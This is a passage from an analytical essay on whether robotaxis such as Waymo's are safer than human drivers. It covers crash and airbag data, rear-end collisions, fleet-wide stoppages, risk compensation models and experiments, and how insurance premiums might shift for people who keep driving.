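- 1 happened when a speeding car hit a line of stopped cars.

A car with a human driver would probably have been hit at the traffic light too. In the other cases, the robotaxi's own behaviour is more likely to have contributed. In one, a Waymo apparently braked for an emergency vehicle that may not have existed. In Phoenix, a Waymo braked for a dog and changed lanes, and the driver behind ran into the Waymo. The reports are Waymo's account, and the driver who ran into the back of the car might describe the braking differently.

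### Why emergency braking had a different effect

A car that brakes more readily than the driver behind expects could avoid one crash and cause another. This seems to have happened with automatic emergency braking, which stops an ordinary car when its driver fails to. Cicchino (2017), in *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems*, used police reports from 22 American states to compare cars that had the optional system with the same models without it. Cars with a warning and automatic braking hit the vehicle in front 50% less often, but other vehicles hit them from behind 20% more often. The risk of being hit from behind therefore rose, as did the share of crashes of that kind.

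Waymo's cars avoid hitting the vehicle ahead without any sign of such an increase. Even the upper end of the interval in Teoh and colleagues' study, 3%, is well below 20%. The most likely reason is that emergency braking takes over only in the last moments. Until then a person is driving, perhaps too fast or too close to the car in front, and the sudden stop leaves the driver behind little time to react. A robotaxi drives the whole way, so it can keep its distance and slow down early, and should rarely need to stop hard. Neither study tested this explanation, but it fits another of Cicchino's results. A simpler system that worked only at speeds up to 19 mph reduced hits from behind by 12%, so automatic braking doesn't have to endanger the car that has it.

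The studies' different comparison groups may also explain some of the gap. Cicchino compared buyers of the same model who had or had not paid for an option, while Teoh and colleagues compared a robotaxi with human drivers in general, some of whom were distracted and braked late and hard. Waymo's 40% advantage could well be smaller against careful drivers in similar cars.

If the two effects multiply, the extra risk from emergency braking is also temporary. A car with the system is 1.2 times as likely to be hit from behind by an ordinary car, but a following car that also has the system is half as likely to hit anything. Once every car has it, there would be 40% fewer rear-end crashes (1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6).

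### Crashes around a stopped robotaxi

According to Understanding AI, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not approved for freeways onto US 101, just south of the Golden Gate Bridge, on a rainy Saturday in October 2025. It stopped in the right lane, about 30 metres past an entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. Cars drove around it for more than two minutes. Then an SUV pulled out to pass and collided with a pickup truck in the next lane. The pickup went through a steel railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Its two passengers complained of back pain.

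This crash is not among the 182 because nothing touched the Waymo. Waymo leaves out such crashes because police data don't list vehicles that made no contact, so including them would count more crashes for Waymo than for human drivers. This is a reasonable way to compare the two, but it excludes the clearest kind of spillover, in which people who never chose a robotaxi are hurt while avoiding one. Understanding AI found only two such crashes among the 78, so adding them would raise the total by less than 3%. The true number may be higher, since a company won't always learn that somebody swerved around its car and crashed further on.

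Most of the mistakes that Waymo's cars may have made in these 78 crashes involved too much caution. One exception was in Santa Monica, where a Waymo braked from 17 to 6 mph before hitting a child near an elementary school during drop-off time. In Scottsdale, a teenager got out of a moving Waymo, which braked hard, ran over his foot and stayed on it for more than eight minutes until rescuers lifted the car. Moving after a collision can be worse. In 2023, a Cruise robotaxi stopped with a woman underneath it after another car had thrown her into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over to the side of the road. A rule to stay still after every collision would have prevented the dragging, but it would also have kept the Waymo on the teenager's foot.

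Robotaxis that share software or a network can all stop at once, whereas a human driver who stops in a bad place blocks one lane. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymos froze at intersections where the traffic lights had gone dark. In Wuhan in April 2026, robotaxis from the Chinese service Apollo Go stopped across the city, including on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed. China publishes no crash data that would show how many people were hurt. A low average crash rate offers little reassurance about this kind of failure, because a single mass stoppage could cause many crashes that no one could have predicted from the earlier record.

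### Inside the car and outside it

Federal reports don't show how the remaining injuries divide between robotaxi passengers and everyone else, but airbag deployments are a rough substitute for that data. Waymo publishes the rate of crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle and the rate in which one deployed in the Waymo. The city figures for the second rate exclude Atlanta, which accounts for only 3% of the miles.

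| Airbag crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Waymo | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| In any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | −82% |
| In the driver's own vehicle, or the Waymo | 1.06 | 0.05 | −95% |
| Only in another vehicle (by subtraction) | 0.55 | 0.24 | −56% |

People inside and outside the robotaxi both benefit, but those inside benefit more. When a human driver is in a crash that sets off an airbag, one goes off in that driver's own car about two times in three. When a Waymo is in such a crash, one goes off in the Waymo about one time in six. Much of this difference comes from Waymos being hit from behind, because front airbags respond to frontal impacts and so protect people in the car that does the hitting. A passenger in the struck car can still hurt her neck without any airbag going off, as the passenger in Atlanta may have done. The table therefore probably exaggerates how far the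 remaining harm has shifted to people outside the robotaxi.

A Waymo may also have nobody inside to be hurt. In Teoh and colleagues' sample, 31 of the 64 cars were empty. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) quotes Koopman's estimate that robotaxis should cause a third as much harm to their occupants as regular taxis even if they drive no better. If both carry a passenger half the time, a regular taxi averages 1.5 people, including the driver, and a robotaxi averages 0.5.

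Waymo replies that its injury figures include people outside the car, who can be hurt whether or not it is empty. It adds that its airbags go off even when nobody is inside, and that crashes that set off an airbag fell by as much as injury crashes did. The airbag argument is stronger because that comparison doesn't depend on whether anyone is in the car.

In a rough check using the IIHS sample, empty seats explain part of the reduction in injuries, but most of it comes from having fewer crashes. Of the 31 crashes involving empty cars, 6 had an injury or an unknown outcome, compared with 15 of the 33 involving occupied cars. If that share had been as high for the empty cars as for the occupied ones, there would have been about 29 such crashes instead of 21. Waymo's rate would then be 66% below the human rate instead of 75%, counting unknown outcomes for both.

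Cyclists and other drivers benefit only from the crashes that robotaxis avoid. If a robotaxi does hit them, it makes no difference to them whether it is empty.

### Which human drivers?

The average human driver is in some ways an easy standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues point out that it reflects how people actually drive rather than how well they could. For someone outside the car, the best comparison is with whoever would otherwise have been driving, and that depends on the trip and the hour.

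Waymo's public figures don't adjust for the time of day. *Do time of day and day of week matter*, a Waymo study by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, does so using traffic data from the company Inrix. Between midnight and 4 a.m., human crash rates were two to six times the average. Human drivers with Waymo's mix of places and hours would have had 1.4 to 1.7 times as many crashes as the average driver. Compared with that benchmark, Waymo had 82% fewer injury crashes and 90% fewer serious ones over 127 million miles. But more human drivers are presumably drunk late at night, so the benchmark may be higher partly because of worse drivers rather than harder conditions.

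Robotaxis may mostly replace taxis and Ubers, whose drivers could be safer than average. In July 2026, researchers at Hunter College and the advocacy group Open Plans compared Waymo with New York's for-hire cars. Open Plans' announcement, *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion*, reported that Waymo's rate of crashes causing death or serious injury was one and a half times the for-hire fleet's. The comparison used 3 Waymo crashes in 220 million miles and 16 for-hire crashes in 1.75 billion miles.

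Miller (2026) noted in *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* that one of the three was the San Francisco crash of January 2025, in which a Tesla going 98 mph started the chain of collisions that reached the Waymo. The more serious problem, according to an opinion piece in City Journal, was that the report had about 13 crashes with a death or serious injury for every fatal one among all New York vehicles, but barely more than one among the for-hire fleet. That ratio would mean taxi drivers hardly ever seriously injured anyone without killing someone. More likely, the taxi data counted as serious only injuries that were life-threatening or could cause long-term disability, while the city's data also included fractures and concussions.

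The researchers have since retracted the safety comparison, citing discrepancies in the city's data, according to an editor's note on Nessen (2026), *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?*. The same analysis found that Waymo had 67% fewer injury crashes than the for-hire fleet, so it would be unwise to rely on that number either. On the report's current page, *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?*, Open Plans calls Waymo's record "encouraging" but still, sensibly, asks for a comparison with professional drivers. Waymo responds that no public data on taxi crashes and mileage would support such a comparison across a wide range of outcomes.

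Driverless cars have been in too few fatal crashes to show whether they are more or less deadly than human drivers. Matthew Raifman, a safety researcher at Berkeley quoted by Zipper, calculated that Waymo had a higher death rate than American drivers, because it had been in two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles, while Americans drive about 80 million miles for each death. But this compares deaths per mile of all traffic with fatal crashes per mile of one fleet, a mismatch much like the one between crash-level and vehicle-level rates. In Teoh and colleagues' data, the average human-driven vehicle was in a fatal crash once every 45 million miles, or about three times in 127 million miles. By the summer of 2026, City Journal still counted two fatal crashes for Waymo, in 220 million miles, compared with about five at the human rate. If Waymo's true rate were the same as the human one,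 a count that low would still occur by chance about one time in seven. Waymo agrees that it doesn't yet have enough miles for a conclusion about deaths, and Koopman thinks it will take about 2 billion.

Koopman also objects that a software update could change how the car behaves overnight, so he would restart the count after every major update. Waymo says that it tests each release before using it and that its record is meant to confirm those tests, not replace them. The long record is still the best evidence about the cars that produced it, but a new version might behave differently in some rare situation.

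### When extra driving cancels the gain

Safer cars can cause more total harm if they drive enough additional miles. In Zipper's example, automated cars are 20% safer than human drivers, and total driving in a country grows by 30%. If automated cars do all the driving, crashes rise by 4% (1.3 × 0.8 = 1.04).

Waymo's advantage is much larger, so its break-even point is far away. With an injury-crash rate 82% lower, a robotaxi mile brings 0.18 times as many injury crashes as a human mile. Total injury crashes therefore rise only if

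robotaxi miles × 0.18 > human miles replaced

or, in other words, if robotaxis drive more than about 5.6 miles for every human mile they replace. Put the other way round, injury crashes fall as long as at least 18% of robotaxi miles replace human driving of average risk. Waymo's own reply to the objection is that its cars would have to increase total driving by more than 80% to cancel the benefit. This understates its case. If robotaxis with an 80% lower rate replaced all human driving, total miles would have to grow fivefold, an increase of 400%.

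The break-even point, however, varies by group. For pedestrians it is about 13 robotaxi miles per human mile replaced, using Waymo's counts of 7 and 93. For drivers of other cars it is about 2.8, using the IIHS rate for two-vehicle crashes, and only 1.9 for front-to-rear injury crashes alone. A large increase in driving could therefore leave other drivers worse off even as total injuries fell.

Real fleets seem to be below all of these limits when they replace car trips, though not far below the limit for front-to-rear crashes. Open Plans estimated that Waymo drives 1.71 miles for every mile with a passenger, because its cars drive empty between rides, compared with 1.49 for New York's Ubers and Lyfts. Replacing an Uber trip with a Waymo trip adds about 15% to the miles driven, but injury crashes would still fall by almost 80% if Uber drivers are about as safe as average. Replacing a trip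 in someone's own car adds 71% to the miles driven, and injury crashes would fall by about 69%.

When a rider would otherwise have walked or taken the subway, her trip adds 1.71 miles of robotaxi traffic for each mile she travels and removes no other driving. If the other riders would all have driven themselves, they must account for at least 31% of passenger miles for injury crashes to fall. Waymo has given no public evidence of how many of its riders leave their own cars at home, according to Streetsblog's *Waymo Is Not In The 'Vision Zero' Toolbox*.

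Empty driving could also increase in New York, where parking is scarce. In California, Waymo's cars park for 58% of the time they spend waiting for a ride. Open Plans calculates that if they could park for only 33% of that time, their empty miles would rise by 37%, to nearly one for every passenger mile. City Journal replies that cars drive fewer empty miles when customers are closer together, so Waymo's share of empty miles should fall in Manhattan. It adds that the city's yellow taxis drive 1.43 empty miles for each mile with a passenger, twice as many as Waymo's cars. Both effects are plausible, and nobody can say which would be larger until robotaxis carry passengers in New York.

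### Citywide injuries

Streetsblog looked at two cities with many robotaxis and found no decline in the number of people hurt. Such cities should eventually see one if robotaxis prevent as many injuries as their crash rates suggest. San Francisco had 2,896 traffic injuries in 2023 and 2,907 in 2025, an increase of 0.4% (Streetsblog gives 2.6%, which doesn't match its own numbers). Deaths there rose from 26 to 27. In Phoenix, 80 pedestrians died in 2019 and 109 in 2023.

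We can't learn anything about robotaxis from the number of pedestrian deaths in Phoenix. In 2023, Waymo drove 6.5 million driverless miles there, while people drove 24 billion miles on the area's ordinary roads. Waymo's share was about one mile in 3,700, far too small to have affected the number of deaths.

San Francisco is a fairer test, but still a weak one. Waymo drove 13.5 million miles in the area in 2024. If all those miles had replaced human driving, then at its local crash rates Waymo would have prevented roughly 80 injury crashes, including some the police would never have recorded. That is less than 3% of the city's yearly injuries. The fleet was larger in 2025, but changes in speeding, policing, street design or traffic volume could easily hide an effect of this size. Waymo was already driving in the city in 2023, so that year is not a true baseline either.

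No published study seems to compare injuries across a whole city before and after robotaxis arrived while controlling for other changes. Such a study could compare neighbourhoods that received many robotaxis with similar ones that received few, and count everyone hurt, including people in crashes that no robotaxi touched. It would cover the pickup truck on US 101, the riders who used to take the bus and any change in how people drive or walk around the new cars.

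## Do people take more risks around safer machines?

Driving carefully takes time and effort. A driver slows down, keeps her distance and looks twice because this makes a crash less likely, and she stops adding precautions when the next one is more trouble than it is worth. If the other vehicle will brake to avoid her, each precaution takes as much time and effort as before but prevents fewer crashes, so she may take fewer precautions. Economists treat this as moral hazard, and road-safety researchers often call it risk compensation.

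Di and colleagues use a formula that shows how the argument works. They measure care on an arbitrary scale and set the chance that an encounter ends in a crash at

1 ÷ (10 × her care + 10 × the other vehicle's care + 1)

If both vehicles are driven with 0.5 units of care, the chance of a crash is 9.1%. If one driver raises her care to 0.6, the chance falls by about 0.8 percentage points, to 8.3%. If the other vehicle is driven with 1.5 units of care, the same extra effort lowers the chance by only about 0.2 points, from 4.8% to 4.5%, so she has much less reason to make it. But even if she took no care at all, the chance would be 6.3%, which is still lower than the 8.3% she achieved by taking more care around an ordinary driver. So people can become more careless around safer machines and still have fewer crashes.

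The argument also assumes that the driver can tell which vehicles are automated, that she trusts them, and that their safe driving can replace her own care. The last assumption sometimes fails, because a robotaxi needs enough room and time to react to avoid a collision. A person who leaves it too little of either may gain little from its quick braking.

### Peltzman and the seat belt

The best-known version of this argument concerns ordinary cars. In the mid to late 1960s, the US government made carmakers fit seat belts, padded instrument panels, energy-absorbing steering columns and other safety features (Econlib, *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*). Engineering studies implied that annual highway deaths would have been 20% higher without them. But the economist Sam Peltzman concluded in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975) that drivers' responses and other offsetting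 effects had cancelled virtually the whole gain. In an interview, Chicago Booth's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he recalls that he asked a research assistant to estimate what the death rate would have been without the rules, and the assistant couldn't find any benefit from them.

Peltzman's data also suggested that harm had shifted from car occupants to pedestrians. Some occupants survived who would otherwise have died, but more pedestrians died and there were more nonfatal accidents. We would expect this if belted drivers drove faster, because a seat belt protects only the person wearing it.

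The claim that drivers cancel the whole gain has not held up well. Garbacz re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (1985) and found little or no offsetting. Crandall and Graham did find some in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (1984), but the engineering benefits were far larger. Winston and Maheshri point out in *An exploration of the offset hypothesis using disaggregate data* that most tests have found some offsetting behaviour, although those tests used totals for whole populations rather than data on individual drivers. They also list examples from outside driving, such as cyclists who ride more dangerous trails when they wear a helmet and people who leave the childproof caps off their medicine. These findings are compatible, because people can take more risks without undoing the whole benefit.

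Seat belt laws provide a better test than Peltzman's national time series, since American states adopted them in different years. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) found that belt use reduced total deaths, though by much less than NHTSA had estimated, and found no significant support for risk compensation. *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) extended the data to 2019 and found that laws letting police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt reduced deaths among vehicle occupants by 5–9%. Most of its estimates showed no change in deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles. When the estimates gave more weight to populous states, however, three of four showed more of these deaths after a state strengthened an existing law. Some risk may therefore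 shift to pedestrians, as Peltzman argued, but far too little to offset the reduction in occupant deaths.

A seat belt makes a crash less harmful to a driver who becomes careless. A robotaxi can protect a careless driver in another car by making a crash less likely, but she loses this protection around other vehicles. If she overestimates the robotaxi's ability to avoid her, its passengers may be hurt along with her.

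### A game between drivers, a manufacturer and a lawmaker

In the full model, Di and colleagues let manufacturers respond to drivers and let the law respond to both. The choices come in this order:

1. A lawmaker sets the standard of care for human drivers relative to the standard for automated cars.
2. A single manufacturer decides how good its cars' sensors will be, which fixes how much care the cars take.
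3. Human drivers decide how much care to take in each encounter.

Each driver weighs the effort of taking care against her expected share of the crash losses. The manufacturer weighs the cost of sensors against its share, and the lawmaker tries to minimise the total cost of crashes and precautions. The manufacturer anticipates how drivers will respond to its cars, and the lawmaker anticipates how both the manufacturer and drivers will respond. When two human drivers meet, they choose their levels of care at the same time. The game is in equilibrium when nobody can lower their costs by changing only their own choice.

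Liability gives drivers some reason to stay careful. If the standards for humans and automated cars are equal, a driver's share of the loss is

automated car's care ÷ (automated car's care + her care)

If the car takes three times as much care as she does, she pays three-quarters of the loss. But crashes are also much less likely, and in the simulations the lower chance of a crash has the stronger effect.

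As automated cars spread, the manufacturer becomes liable for more crashes and buys better sensors. Human drivers respond by taking less care around its cars. This continues until about 70% of vehicles are automated, after which the manufacturer spends slightly less on sensors and human drivers become slightly more careful again. Despite the drop in human care, the total crash rate falls throughout as the share of automated cars grows.

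In this model, the greater danger comes from a careless manufacturer. When Di and colleagues make the manufacturer care much more about the cost of sensors, its cars drive less carefully than people do. Human drivers then become more careful to protect themselves, but total crashes still rise until automated cars make up about 40% of traffic. Giving automated cars separate lanes can also increase crashes, because a manufacturer whose cars never meet human drivers buys worse sensors. Total crashes are then higher than in mixed traffic until about 60% of vehicles are automated.

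The lawmaker's best policy also changes, from being stricter with human drivers to being stricter with automated cars once they make up more than half of traffic. This shift makes the cars safer and the people around them more careless. A rule that is always very strict with automated cars keeps human care low throughout. While automated cars are a minority, the best policy allows slightly more crashes than equal standards would, because it also counts the cost of precautions. Courts may require something different of drivers and manufacturers.

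These results depend on numbers that Di and colleagues chose, partly to ensure that the game has a single equilibrium. They tried to match the crash rates to real data but apparently made an arithmetic mistake. A study of 109 drivers recorded 69 crashes among 8,295 incidents, which is a rate of 0.008, but Di and colleagues give it as 0.08. They compare this with 0.0027 for Waymo's test cars, so the human rate looks about 30 times as high when it should be about 3 times as high. The denominators are also doubtful, because Di and colleagues use incidents to stand in for all encounters between human drivers, and moments when a test driver had to intervene to stand in for all of Waymo's encounters.

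The model's conclusions have therefore been presented with more confidence than it supports. In Columbia Engineering's account, Di says, "We know that human drivers will take more risks" if they think the roads have become safer. The simulations show that drivers would do so if they made the trade-offs the model assumes, but not that real drivers do.

### The last two cars in a line

*Legal Framework for Rear-End Crashes in Mixed-Traffic Platooning* (Chen and Di, 2023) applies the same idea to a line of cars, or platoon, that has to stop. The cars are travelling at 60 feet per second (about 41 mph), 1.4 seconds apart, when the first one brakes. The modellers decide whether the ten cars behind it react quickly or slowly, and only the last two drivers choose for themselves. Each can pay attention and react in 0.5 seconds, or relax and take up to 2.5 seconds. The loss from a crash between them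 grows with the square of the collision speed.

The model is a matrix game, a table of what each driver gains or loses under every combination of choices. In some cases neither driver has one best choice, so at equilibrium each reacts quickly with some probability.

When the cars ahead react quickly, the last car in a line has more room to stop. Compared with a car that uses its whole 1.4-second gap to react, one that reacts in 0.5 seconds gives the last car 54 more feet, and one that takes 2.5 seconds gives it 66 fewer. As more cars ahead react quickly, the last two drivers have room to react more slowly, and on average they do. When one of the two is an automated car, it reacts faster than the human driver.

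Chen and Di then compare three ways to divide the loss. The last column gives the share borne by a driver who took 2.5 seconds when the other took 0.5.

| Rule | Who pays | Slow driver's share |
|---|---|---|
| No-fault | Each driver pays half | 50% |
| Contributory | A driver slower than 1.5 seconds pays everything, unless both were slow | 100% |
| Comparative | Shares rise steeply with reaction time | 88% |

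Under the no-fault rule, a driver who reacts slowly pays for only half of the damage, so she has less reason to pay attention. But the rule changes behaviour only when fewer than about 30% of the ten cars ahead react quickly. Above that level, all three rules lead to the same reaction times. The contributory and comparative rules give the same results throughout, probably because they assign the slow driver nearly the same share of the damage. This conflicts with a 1989 study by White, cited by Chen and Di, which found that drivers had more incentive to be careful under contributory rules than under comparative ones.

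Oddly, drivers in the platoon model stop paying attention above about 55 mph because they can't avoid the crash anyway. The model also fixes the gap between cars, although following too closely is probably the most obvious way to take advantage of a car that brakes well. Chen and Di chose most of the values themselves and did not fit the model to crash data. They report reaction times, not crash numbers, so the model doesn't show whether the extra room outweighs the extra inattention.

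### Stepping out in front of a car that always stops

Pedestrians could have more to gain than drivers from a car that always yields. Di and colleagues cite the planning scholar Adam Millard-Ball, who argues in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018) that people may step into the road even when an automated car has the right of way, because they expect it to take evasive action. This resembles the game of chicken, in which each side wants to go first but both lose badly if neither gives way. A pedestrian normally waits because the driver might be distracted, drunk or angry. A pedestrian who is sure the car will stop can always go first.

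If a pedestrian steps in front of a car because she expects it to be automated and to stop, and she is right, she saves a few seconds and delays its passengers. A sudden stop may also jolt them, and a driver following too closely may hit their car from behind. If she mistakes an ordinary car for an automated one, or steps out too late for any car to stop, she bears most of the harm.

Someone who wants to harass a robotaxi's passengers can stop the car by standing in front of it. The passengers bear that risk because they can't drive away. Crash statistics don't include these incidents, because the car stops in time to avoid a crash.

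Chen and Di write that researchers have already observed moral hazard in traffic. But the works they cite include Millard-Ball's argument and an evolutionary game by Chatterjee and Davis, in which drivers react more slowly and follow more closely as automated cars spread. Both are theories about how people would behave around driverless cars, so neither is evidence that people do behave that way.

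### An experiment with automated trucks

In *Occlusion-induced risk and interventions in pedestrian-autonomous truck interactions on multi-lane roads* (Ye, Che and colleagues, 2026), 54 people aged 20 to 29 crossed a virtual two-lane street without traffic lights, wearing a headset and moving with a handheld controller. Two automated vehicles, either both trucks or both cars, approached in the near lane and stopped. An automated car approached in the far lane and either yielded or kept going. Each person completed all eight combinations of near-lane vehicle type, far-lane car behavior and weather (sunny or rainy), plus three trials that tested warnings.

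On a ten-point scale, people rated the danger in the near lane 3 points higher with trucks than with cars, and rain added another point. Ye and colleagues also report that people had a larger safety margin in front of trucks in dry weather. They interpret this as risk compensation in reverse, where people are more careful because the vehicle seems more dangerous. The extra margin disappeared in the rain, when trucks need even more room to stop.

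The evidence that people crossed more cautiously is weaker than it looks. The near-lane measure divides the vehicle's speed by the product of its braking rate and a time gap. The gap is negative if the pedestrian clears the lane before the vehicle would have arrived. Ye and colleagues treat lower values as safer, but on a dry road, someone who clears the lane 5 seconds ahead of a car scores about −0.3, while someone who clears it 0.2 seconds ahead scores about −8, so the narrower escape counts as safer. The trucks lowered the average by only 0.29, so a few narrow escapes could have produced the difference.

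People also reached the far lane about one second later when the near vehicles were trucks. They may have been more cautious around trucks, or they may have just waited for the vehicle in front of them to stop. The trucks in the experiment had weaker brakes, and from 50 km/h they took about 1.0 seconds longer than the cars to stop in the dry and 1.4 seconds longer in the rain. Waiting for them to stop would have delayed people by about the same amount.

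The result for the far lane is more convincing. Behind a truck, people's time advantage over the car in the far lane was about 1.5 seconds shorter. Ye and colleagues attribute 73% of this loss to the truck blocking the view and the rest to people entering the lane later. The truck could stop perfectly and still expose a pedestrian to another vehicle. This effect comes mainly from the truck's size, so an ordinary truck would presumably cause it too.

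A message projected onto the road ahead of the hidden car recovered about a quarter of a second. A written warning on the truck and an alarm made people feel more at risk, but neither measurably improved their safety margin.

The experiment cannot show whether people are more careless around machines than around human drivers, because every vehicle in it was automated. The participants were also young, mostly students, and knew that nothing could hit them. The experiment does show that people don't treat all automated vehicles as safe. A large one can frighten them, and the theory predicts that frightened people take more care.

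### Could carelessness cancel the gain?

Crash records are a more direct test because they already include the effects of any carelessness people show around robotaxis. By June 2026, Waymo had counted 7 pedestrian crashes that injured someone, while human drivers would have had about 93 over the same distance. Waymo's cars also had fewer crashes with cyclists and were hit from behind less often. Some people may well take advantage of the cars, but so far the cars have prevented more crashes than this behavior has caused.

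Waymo's injury crashes with pedestrians would have to become about 13 times as frequent (93 ÷ 7) to cancel the safety improvement. Hits from behind would have to rise by only two-thirds if their rate is 40% below the human rate, as Teoh and colleagues estimate with some uncertainty. Tailgating is therefore the more important behaviour to monitor, particularly as a following driver can see that the car ahead is a robotaxi and learn how it brakes. But half of the rear-end hits that Understanding AI examined happened while the Waymo was at a stop sign or traffic light, where inattention seems a more likely cause than trust in its brakes.

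Waymo's record mostly covers people who seldom encounter a driverless car. They may not have learned yet how much risk they can take around one, and Di and colleagues' model predicts that people will keep becoming less careful until automated cars are common. Researchers could check for this by tracking crash rates in the neighbourhoods where robotaxis have operated longest.

The size of the danger depends on whether people become careless only around AI vehicles or in all their driving. In the invented town from the encounter model, a human driver has 1 solo crash per million miles, plus 4 crashes with other vehicles if those all have human drivers, or 1.6 if they are all AI vehicles. If people become careless only around AI vehicles, the rate of 1.6 would have to rise to 4, two and a half times as high, before human drivers lost their whole gain, whatever the share of AI vehicles. If people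 become careless in all their driving and half the vehicles are AI vehicles, a rise of about 32% in all their crash rates, including solo crashes, is enough, because it takes their total from 3.8 back to the 5 they would have with no AI vehicles.

Di and colleagues rule out the second possibility by assumption. Their drivers always know what kind of vehicle they are facing and take the same care as before around other humans. Real people may carry habits from one kind of car to the other, especially if automated cars come to look like ordinary ones. Suppose that the number of pedestrians who step out without looking rises in proportion to automated cars' share of traffic, p. The chance that the next car has a human driver is 1 − p, so the extra danger from human-driven cars is proportional to p(1 − p). This danger is greatest when half the cars are automated, because the habit and the drivers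 who might not stop are then both common. A pedestrian hurt this way would not appear in any robotaxi company's crash record, because the car that hit her had a human driver.

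## Will people who keep driving pay more for insurance?

In a town with many robotaxis, a person who keeps driving may have fewer crashes than before and still pay more for insurance. Her premium depends partly on the average cost of insuring the other drivers in her pool, and that average changes when some of them stop driving.

### How a premium follows the pool

If everyone in an insurance pool pays the same premium, that premium has to cover the pool's average cost. Suppose a pool has 100 drivers. Fifty cost the insurer $600 a year each in claims, and the other fifty cost $1,400 each. Before overhead and profit, each driver pays $1,000. Then 40 drivers switch to automated cars and leave the pool. If all 40 are low-cost drivers, the remaining 60 cost $76,000 in total, so the premium rises to $1,267. If all 40 are high-cost drivers, the premium falls to $733.

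People who keep driving also benefit from safer traffic. In the encounter model, a human driver has 19% fewer crashes when AI vehicles make up 40% of traffic. The table is based on the assumption that claims fall by the same proportion.

| Who switches | Premium before the safety gain | Premium after it | Change from $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 low-cost drivers | $1,267 | $1,023 | +2% |
| 20 of each | $1,000 | $808 | −19% |
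| 40 high-cost drivers | $733 | $593 | −41% |

With these numbers, the premium rises only if at least 38 of the 40 switchers are low-cost drivers. A wider gap between the two groups' costs would make a rise more likely. If low-cost drivers cost $200 and high-cost drivers cost $1,800, and only low-cost drivers switched, the premium would rise by 24%.

Even the 2% rise is unfair to a careful driver who keeps driving. Her expected claims fall from $600 to $485 because the roads are safer for her too, but her premium rises to $1,023. She used to pay $400 more than her expected claims and now pays $538 more.

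### Why careful drivers might leave first

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) uses second-hand cars to explain how a market can lose its best members. Buyers can't tell a good used car from a bad one, so they offer a price that reflects average quality. Owners of good cars find this too low and don't sell. The average car on sale is then worse, so buyers offer less, and the owners of fairly good cars withdraw as well.

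Insurance customers know things about their own risk that the insurer doesn't. Suppose five drivers cost their insurer $600, $800, $1,000, $1,200 and $1,400 a year, and each will give up driving if the premium is at least $300 more than that driver's cost.

1. The first premium is $1,000, so the $600 driver leaves.
2. The average for the other four is $1,100, so the $800 driver leaves.
3. The average for the last three is $1,200. The $1,000 driver is overpaying by only $200, so everyone stays.

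This spiral ends with three drivers still in the pool. If people left as soon as they overpaid by any amount, only the $1,400 driver would remain. How far a spiral goes depends on how much people dislike the alternative. A cheap, pleasant robotaxi service would make leaving easier.

Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz added competition between insurers in a 1976 paper, *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets*. In their model, a rival can attract the low-risk customers in a shared pool with a cheaper policy that has a high deductible, the part of each loss that the customer pays. Low-risk customers accept because they expect few losses, while high-risk customers prefer full cover. If the market settles at all, high-risk customers pay a price that matches their risk for full cover, and low-risk customers pay less for partial cover. The low-risk group is worse off because insurers can't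 identify its members, who would otherwise buy full cover at a price that matched their own risk. Careful people who keep driving might therefore get a larger deductible instead of a larger premium, and pay more of the bill themselves after a crash.

### When insurers can tell drivers apart

Risk classification needs no hidden information. An insurer charges a 19-year-old more than a 45-year-old because it can see their ages and knows that young drivers have more crashes. Jin and Vasserman (2021), in *Buying Data from Consumers*, summarise American car insurance prices roughly as

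premium = base rate × driver × vehicle × location × record × amount of cover + loading

The record includes past claims, traffic violations and, often, credit history. The loading pays for overhead and profit.

If the insurer in the example could identify the two kinds of driver, it would charge them $600 and $1,400 from the start. After the switch it would charge $485 and $1,131, regardless of which drivers had left. The average premium could still rise because most of the remaining drivers were expensive to insure, but no individual would pay more than before.

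Classification also changes which drivers save the most on insurance by giving up their cars. When everybody pays $1,000, careful and careless drivers save the same amount. When premiums match costs, a careless driver saves $1,400 and a careful one $600. Accurate prices therefore encourage careless drivers to switch first, whereas in Akerlof's spiral the lowest-risk people leave first.

An insurer that can see a risk but isn't allowed to charge for it has the same problem as one that can't see it. *Testing for Adverse Selection in Insurance Markets* (Cohen and Siegelman, 2010) describes how Harvard University changed its health insurance subsidy in the 1990s, so that the most generous plan cost employees about $500 a year more. The people who left it for a cheaper type of plan were four to five years younger than those who stayed, and they had lower medical costs. The insurer knew everyone's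 age, but its contract with Harvard did not allow it to set premiums by age.

Laws that restrict the information car insurers may use to set premiums could produce the same result. According to *Insuring Vehicles as they Transition from Human-Driven towards Autonomous*, a 2025 literature review from the Casualty Actuarial Society, American drivers with poor credit pay 75% more on average than those with good credit, regardless of how they drive. Banning the use of credit scores would help a careful driver with little money. But if credit predicts claims, the ban would also raise premiums for drivers with good credit and give them a reason to leave.

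### Do drivers know more than their insurers?

Economists test for adverse selection by checking whether people who buy more cover also have more accidents than others who look the same to the insurer. Chiappori and Salanié (2000), in *Testing for Asymmetric Information in Insurance Markets*, ran this test on French drivers with one to three years' experience. They used the facts available to insurers to predict each driver's choice of cover and accidents, then checked whether the parts these facts couldn't explain were linked. They found that new drivers who bought more than the legal minimum were no more likely to have an accident than similar drivers who didn't.

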